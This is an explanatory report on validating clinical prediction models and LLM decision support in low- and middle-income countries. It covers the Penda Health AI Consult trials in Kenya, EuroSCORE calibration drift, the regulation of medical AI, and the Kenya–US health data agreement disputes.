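With 100 records, a hospital can detect only a large error. If the model predicted 10 deaths and 25 patients die, adjusting *a* will probably improve the predictions, but if 12 die, the hospital should keep the model unchanged and collect more data. It has too few deaths to estimate *b* or choose a threshold by sensitivity, and it can learn almost nothing about villagers. Joining a federation or borrowing a model adapted at a similar hospital nearby would help more than training its own. The model adapted in Ho Chi Minh City did as well in Hanoi as the model adapted in Hanoi.

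With 1,000 records, the hospital can estimate both *a* and *b* and choose its own threshold. It can also try transfer learning if the developer shares the model's weights, and compare the result with a simple local model with few predictors. It should adapt the models on earlier patients and test them on later ones, as the researchers did in Vietnam. The later group will be too small for a precise test, so the hospital needs to keep recording outcomes after it chooses a model.

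With 10,000 records, a hospital can reasonably train its own model and keep several thousand patients for testing. It should test a recalibrated foreign model on the same patients, because the local model may not perform better. It can also check calibration among villagers and correct their predictions separately if necessary. A rarer outcome limits these options, because 10,000 records at 1% mortality contain only 100 deaths, as many as 1,000 records at 10% mortality.

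## Should a model be used before it has been tested locally?

A hospital that treats 500 people with pneumonia a year needs two years to collect 1,000 records, and its doctors have to make decisions in the meantime. Supporters of early use argue that an untested model may still beat the care those patients would otherwise get. Opponents reply that it may be worse, and that where deaths go unrecorded, nobody would notice.

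### The arguments on each side

The main argument for using a model before local testing is the shortage of staff. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. In Kenya, many primary care patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and often has nobody senior to ask. The paper also cites an estimate that 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in LMICs occur among people who had already reached the health system, so better decisions in existing clinics could save many lives.

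Penda Health, a private network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, gives an idea of how much room there is for improvement. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 sets of notes that clinicians had written before asking a language model for advice. They found a safety concern in 37% of the notes, most often an unsuitable drug or a serious diagnosis that the clinician had not considered. In 9%, the possible harm was severe or life-threatening.

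Opponents of using a model before local testing worry most about harm that nobody detects. If a model wrongly rates a patient with pneumonia as low risk and the patient dies at home, the death may go unrecorded, or it may look like any other death from pneumonia.

Using untested models only where patients are poor also looks like a double standard. Rich countries often fall short of the higher standard themselves. *From Data Poverty to Data Sovereignty* (Rana, Bhagat and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of AI devices cleared for sale in the United States, in which only 9% of the files included a prospective study done after the device went on sale. But an American model is less risky in another American hospital than in Malawi, where patients and treatment differ much more from those in the training data. Onuh adds in *AI in healthcare risks could exclude 5 billion people* that communities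 that repeatedly experience errors may come to distrust health institutions as well as the software.

### Comparing a model with the care patients get now

Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 people with fever, 50 of whom are seriously ill and need the district hospital. Its staff refer 30 of the 50, along with 70 people who do not need to go. Where its developers tested it, a foreign model caught 90% of serious cases and gave false alarms for 10% of other patients. In this clinic, it would catch 80% and give false alarms for about 25%.

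| | Staff alone | Model, as tested abroad | Model in this clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seriously ill patients referred | 30 | 45 | 40 |
| Other patients referred | 70 | 95 | 240 |
| All referrals | 100 | 140 | 280 |
| Seriously ill patients seen if the hospital has 150 places | 30 | 45 | 21 |

Even in this clinic, the model catches ten more serious cases than the staff do, but it also raises 170 more false alarms, or 17 needless journeys for each extra case. That may well be worthwhile for suspected meningitis, but probably not for an illness that could safely wait a day, especially if the bus fare costs a family several days' income.

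False alarms can also harm other patients, as the last row shows. If the hospital can see only 150 people and takes them in the order they arrive, the model's false alarms fill the queue with people who don't need to be there, and the hospital sees nine fewer seriously ill patients than it would with staff alone.

The claim that an imperfect model is better than the available care depends on the first and third columns of the table, and a clinic can't fill in either without local data. Results from elsewhere are a poor substitute because, in the comparison of 171 studies, models no longer outperformed clinicians outside the places where they had been developed.

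Using a model before local testing is easiest to defend where patients would otherwise not be examined. The Singapore model for diabetic eye damage missed about 54 of the 697 Zambian eyes that needed referral, but without screening, all 697 could have gone unnoticed. Even then, patients need an eye clinic to go to, and someone the model wrongly clears may ignore later symptoms.

### Is any model ever validated?

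Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that no number of tests can permanently establish that a model is valid. Like Collins and colleagues, they point out that performance varies between places and over time.

One example is EuroSCORE, which predicts death after heart surgery. Researchers followed its performance in 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011.

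| | Patients who died | Average predicted risk | O/E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the period | 4.1% | 5.6% | 0.73 |
| End of the period | 2.8% | 7.6% | 0.37 |

The AUC did not decline steadily, so it would not have revealed the problem. Van Calster and colleagues recommend validating a model locally before using it, then monitoring and updating it. They also question journals that require an external validation with every new model, because researchers may report only the tests that went well.

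Sperrin, Riley and colleagues made a related proposal in 2022, called targeted validation. They argue that researchers should first decide where a model is meant to be used and then test it in that population and setting. Good performance in Boston would then be little evidence that a model works at a hospital in Lilongwe. A model built on representative data from Lilongwe, however, might need only careful internal testing before use there. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues went further in 2023 and proposed replacing external validation with repeated tests at each hospital that uses a model.

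The main disagreement is over the value of tests done elsewhere. Van Calster and colleagues would be reassured if a model had done well in dozens of varied, recent settings, though they say this could not guarantee that it would do well in the next one. Such evidence matters most to small hospitals. Under a common rule of thumb, a test needs at least 100 to 200 patients with the outcome, so a hospital with 20 pneumonia deaths a year would need five to ten years of data, and treatment could change in that time. If every hospital had to complete its own test first, the smallest ones could never use a model. A joint test by several similar district hospitals, with results reported for each, would be a reasonable compromise.

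Monitoring a model's performance can also mislead, because a useful model changes the outcomes it predicts. Suppose the pneumonia score correctly predicts risk under ordinary care. At Hospital A, 70 of the 250 patients with two or three points would die without intensive monitoring, and monitoring saves 20 of them. The ratio of observed to expected deaths (O/E) in this group is then 50/70, or 0.71, so the score appears to overestimate risk. If the hospital multiplied the group's predictions by 0.71, the predicted risk for patients with two points would fall from 20% to 14%. This is below the 15% threshold, so they would no longer get the monitoring that had kept some of them alive. Before recalibrating, the hospital has to check whether fewer patients died than predicted because the score was wrong or because the extra care worked.

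### Silent trials and staged introduction

In a silent trial, a model calculates a risk for each new patient, but staff do not see it. Researchers later compare the predictions with patients' outcomes. Because the model cannot influence care, it cannot distort the outcomes used to test it. The trial also shows how often predictor values are missing on a busy ward, which a study with specially trained data collectors may underestimate.

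A silent trial needs the same follow-up as any other validation, including the difficult task of tracing patients after discharge. It also delays any benefit and cannot show whether staff would act on the predictions. *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon, Shimelash and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan for a similar study in two districts of Rwanda. The study will use audio recordings of consultations between community health workers and patients to assess how useful language models could have been to the health workers.

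If a model does well while its predictions are hidden from staff, a hospital can introduce it in stages, for example by giving it to half the staff at first. Choosing that half at random gives the fairest comparison. The hospital can also decide beforehand which results would make it stop using the model.

For a risk score with few predictors, a silent trial requires little work beyond following up patients, so there is little reason to skip it unless patients are dying for lack of any alternative. In an epidemic of a new disease, a hospital might reasonably use a foreign score from the first day, provided it records every prediction and outcome so that it can test the score on the first few hundred patients.

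### The Penda Health studies

Penda's AI Consult is the best-studied example of staged introduction in the sources on LMIC clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes its development, starting with a version introduced in February 2024 that let clinicians press a button to get a language model's comments on a patient's notes. Penda's quality team audited 100 random cases and found no unsafe advice.

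In the later independent review, which covered July to September 2024, physicians judged that the model had given potentially harmful advice in 115 of the 1,469 cases (7.8%), including 37 with major safety concerns. At that rate, Penda's audit of 100 cases should have found about eight, so chance does not explain why it found none. Penda's staff may have judged the advice more leniently, or the advice may have changed between the two periods. Even finding no harmful advice in 100 cases is compatible with a true rate of about 3%.

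Some of the errors arose from local conditions. The model treated an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal, although saturation is normally lower at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. It also read "FGC", a clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision.

Agweyu and colleagues also found that clinicians followed the harmful advice at least partly in 67 of the 115 cases. In 118 cases, the advice reduced or removed a risk in the original notes. Clinicians changed nothing in 62% of all cases, so much of the good advice had no effect. At follow-up, the researchers found no patients who had been harmed.

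The second version, introduced in January 2025, checks the notes automatically and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians must read and acknowledge a red alert before continuing. In early tests, red alerts for gaps in the patient's history appeared too often, so Penda relaxed the threshold. Two studies then compared clinicians with and without this version.

| | Korom and colleagues | Randomised trial by Agweyu and colleagues |
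|---|---|---|
| Size | 39,849 visits | 9,347 patients analysed |
| Quality of care, as judged from notes | 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors | Odds of an appropriate diagnosis 1.74 times as high |
| Result for patients, with and without the assistant | 3.8% and 4.3% not feeling better | 2.2% and 2.0% had treatment failure |
| Statistically significant difference for patients? | No | No |

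The first study's authors work for Penda, Nairobi County and OpenAI, which supplies the language model. Both studies judged quality partly from written notes, and the assistant prompts clinicians to write fuller ones, so some of the apparent improvement may be in the notes rather than the care.

The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the assistant between April and July 2025. Treatment failure meant that within 14 days a patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the assistant, but after adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower. The adjustment matters partly because the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics. At one clinic, 329 patients saw an officer with the assistant and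 24 saw one without it.

The adjusted result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Penda has more than 1,000 visits a day, so the assistant might prevent a dozen failures daily or have no benefit. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate. They estimate that detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions would require more than 100,000 patients. They found no sign of serious harm from the assistant, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

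These results weaken the claim that waiting for a test leads to many deaths, at least for this assistant in these clinics. The assistant might help more in rural or public clinics, where care may already be worse. Penda regularly audited its clinicians, and simple computerised reminders, together with other quality-improvement work, had earlier raised adherence to guidelines from 40% to more than 90%. A fair test of a new AI tool should therefore compare it with cheap reminders as well as with unaided staff. The trial used GPT-4o, and newer language models may give better advice.

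Penda's results are of little help in judging whether a hospital can safely use an untested risk score. AI Consult comments on notes in words and does not give a probability, so researchers cannot calculate its O/E or recalibrate it, and must instead ask experts to judge the advice or measure what happens to patients. Researchers can check a risk score much more directly, and it always gives the same risk for the same inputs. But an accurate score helps nobody if staff ignore it, so both kinds of tool need a test of what happens when clinicians use them. The Kenyan and Rwandan studies of models for children measured only how accurate the predictions were, not whether using the models helped the children.

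### Law and advice

Most documents that call for representative data and local testing are advice. According to the safety review of AI Consult, WHO wants developers and health systems to evaluate AI in real local conditions before using it at scale. Rana and colleagues cite WHO's warning that unrepresentative datasets can entrench inequality. WHO's guidance binds a hospital or company only if a government turns it into law.

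TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a checklist of 27 items that researchers should report about a prediction model, including where its data came from and how they dealt with fairness. A journal can require it, but a study that included no patients from LMICs can still comply in full if it reports this. The STANDING Together recommendations, which are also voluntary and from 2024, ask the people who compile health datasets to document who is included and who is missing, and ask developers to check how a model performs for groups at risk of harm.

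The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires developers of high-risk systems to use data that sufficiently represent the people on whom the system will be used, and to take account of the geographical setting. High-risk systems include most AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment. These rules do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act set a start date of August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it until August 2028. The rules cover systems sold or used in the EU, so a model could comply with data from European patients without having been tested in Malawi.

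India's Medical Devices Rules of 2017, which now cover medical software, generally require a clinical investigation for a new kind of device. But the regulator can waive the Indian study if the device has been on sale for at least two years in the US, the UK, Canada, Australia or Japan and there is no evidence that it would perform differently in Indian patients. The second condition is circular for a prediction model, because only a test in India could produce such evidence. The company must promise to run a study once the product is on sale.

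In Kenya, the Pharmacy and Poisons Board, which regulates medical devices, decided that AI Consult fell outside its remit, so the law on devices did not require the trial. The trial still needed approval from an ethics committee, two counties and the national research commission, but another clinic network might introduce a similar assistant without running one.

Buyers can sometimes demand more than regulators do. Rana and colleagues describe an English health service award that pays its final instalment only if a product meets targets for accuracy and fairness on a national set of chest images. A health ministry in an LMIC could likewise make local results a condition of payment if it had a suitable dataset.

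### Who supplies the data, who benefits and who can refuse

Local testing and training both need patients' records, so fairness also depends on who controls those records. Rana and colleagues define data sovereignty as decision-making power over the collection, use and benefits of data, held by the institutions closest to the patients. Keeping data on servers inside a country does not by itself give those institutions that power.

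Rana and colleagues give the example of MIDAS, an Indian programme that grades medical image collections for quality and representativeness. Its first collection has 1,000 images of mouth lesions from six cancer centres, under a licence that bars commercial use. People downloaded it 738 times in its first month on India's national AI platform, which shows demand but not yet any benefit to patients. To support the programme, Rana and colleagues also write that chest X-ray models lose up to 25 points of AUC in African populations, but the study they cite tested models based on vital signs and blood tests in Britain and Vietnam.

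A dispute between Kenya and the United States shows how hard such control can be to secure. In December 2025, the two governments signed a five-year health agreement worth about $2.5 billion, of which the US was to pay $1.6 billion. *Health Data Protection and Governance under the Kenya–US Health Agreement* (Maleche, Sekalala and Wafula, 2026) describes the terms of a separate agreement on data. Kenya would supply aggregated data from its national health systems and keep ownership of the data, and Kenyan law would prevail in a conflict. Kenya would withhold data on individuals "to the maximum extent practical".

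Aggregated data cannot be used to train a prediction model, so the agreement as written did not transfer much training data, though its wording could be read as allowing individual records.

Maleche and colleagues, two of whom work for the Kenyan rights group KELIN, call the arrangement ownership without control. They argue that Kenya had no clear way to check how the US used the data, have them deleted or keep them out of other datasets. They also warn that people who fear misuse may avoid HIV or tuberculosis clinics. Those people would then go without care and be missing from the records, so any model trained on the records would have less data on patients like them.

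In JURIST's commentary *Kenya's Health Data Deal With the US* (2026), Shirley Genga considers it a success that Kenyan law takes priority, but objects that the agreement does not mention AI, which might identify people from anonymised data. Amref's *The Kenya-US health deal is pragmatic, but could have been done better* notes that the agreement allowed the sharing of genetic sequences from pathogens, which companies can use to develop vaccines and tests, but guaranteed Kenya nothing in return.

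Kenya's High Court suspended the deal within weeks. The Court of Appeal lifted the suspension in May 2026 and gave its reasons in October, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). The judges' reasoning was similar to that of supporters of early use. They held that people could die if treatment for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria were interrupted, and that this outweighed the risk of letting the programme run during the legal challenge.

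On 8 December 2026, the High Court declared both agreements void. According to KELIN's *High Court of Kenya Declares the Kenya* (2026), Justice Patricia Nyaundi ruled that the government had breached the constitution's requirements for public participation, transparency and accountability. ABC News' *A Kenyan court nullifies a $2.5bn 'America First' health deal* (2026) reports that the court also refused the government's request to suspend the ruling for 30 days. As KELIN describes it, the ruling concerns how the government made the agreements. It does not establish that sharing aggregated data is always unlawful, so a new agreement might be upheld if the public had a real say in it.

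Zimba (2026), in *Zambia to sign revised U.S. health deal without patient data*, reports that at least nine African countries agreed to send health data and specimens to the US within five days of a request. The US could share them with up to ten American organisations to develop tests and treatments. The supplying countries would have to pay for any resulting treatment, and would get it only after the US had met its own needs.

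Zimbabwe refused a deal in February 2026, partly because of these terms, and in September the US ended all its health aid there. allAfrica's *Zambia Finalises U.S.$1.5 Bln Us Health Funding Deal* (2026) reports that Ghana will also miss out on funding after rejecting the terms. Zambia held out and in October announced a revised deal, with $1.5 billion from the US and no clauses on patient data or specimens. Countries can therefore refuse, but one that depends on foreign money for HIV drugs risks its patients' treatment by doing so.

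Refusing to share data can also leave a country's patients out of the training data for prediction models. Federated learning can partly solve this because the records stay in each hospital. For hospitals that do share records, a useful minimum benefit would be the finished model, including its full formula and the right to test it and publish the results. Outside researchers cannot test a model without its formula, and this prevented them from testing nine of the children's models in Kenya.
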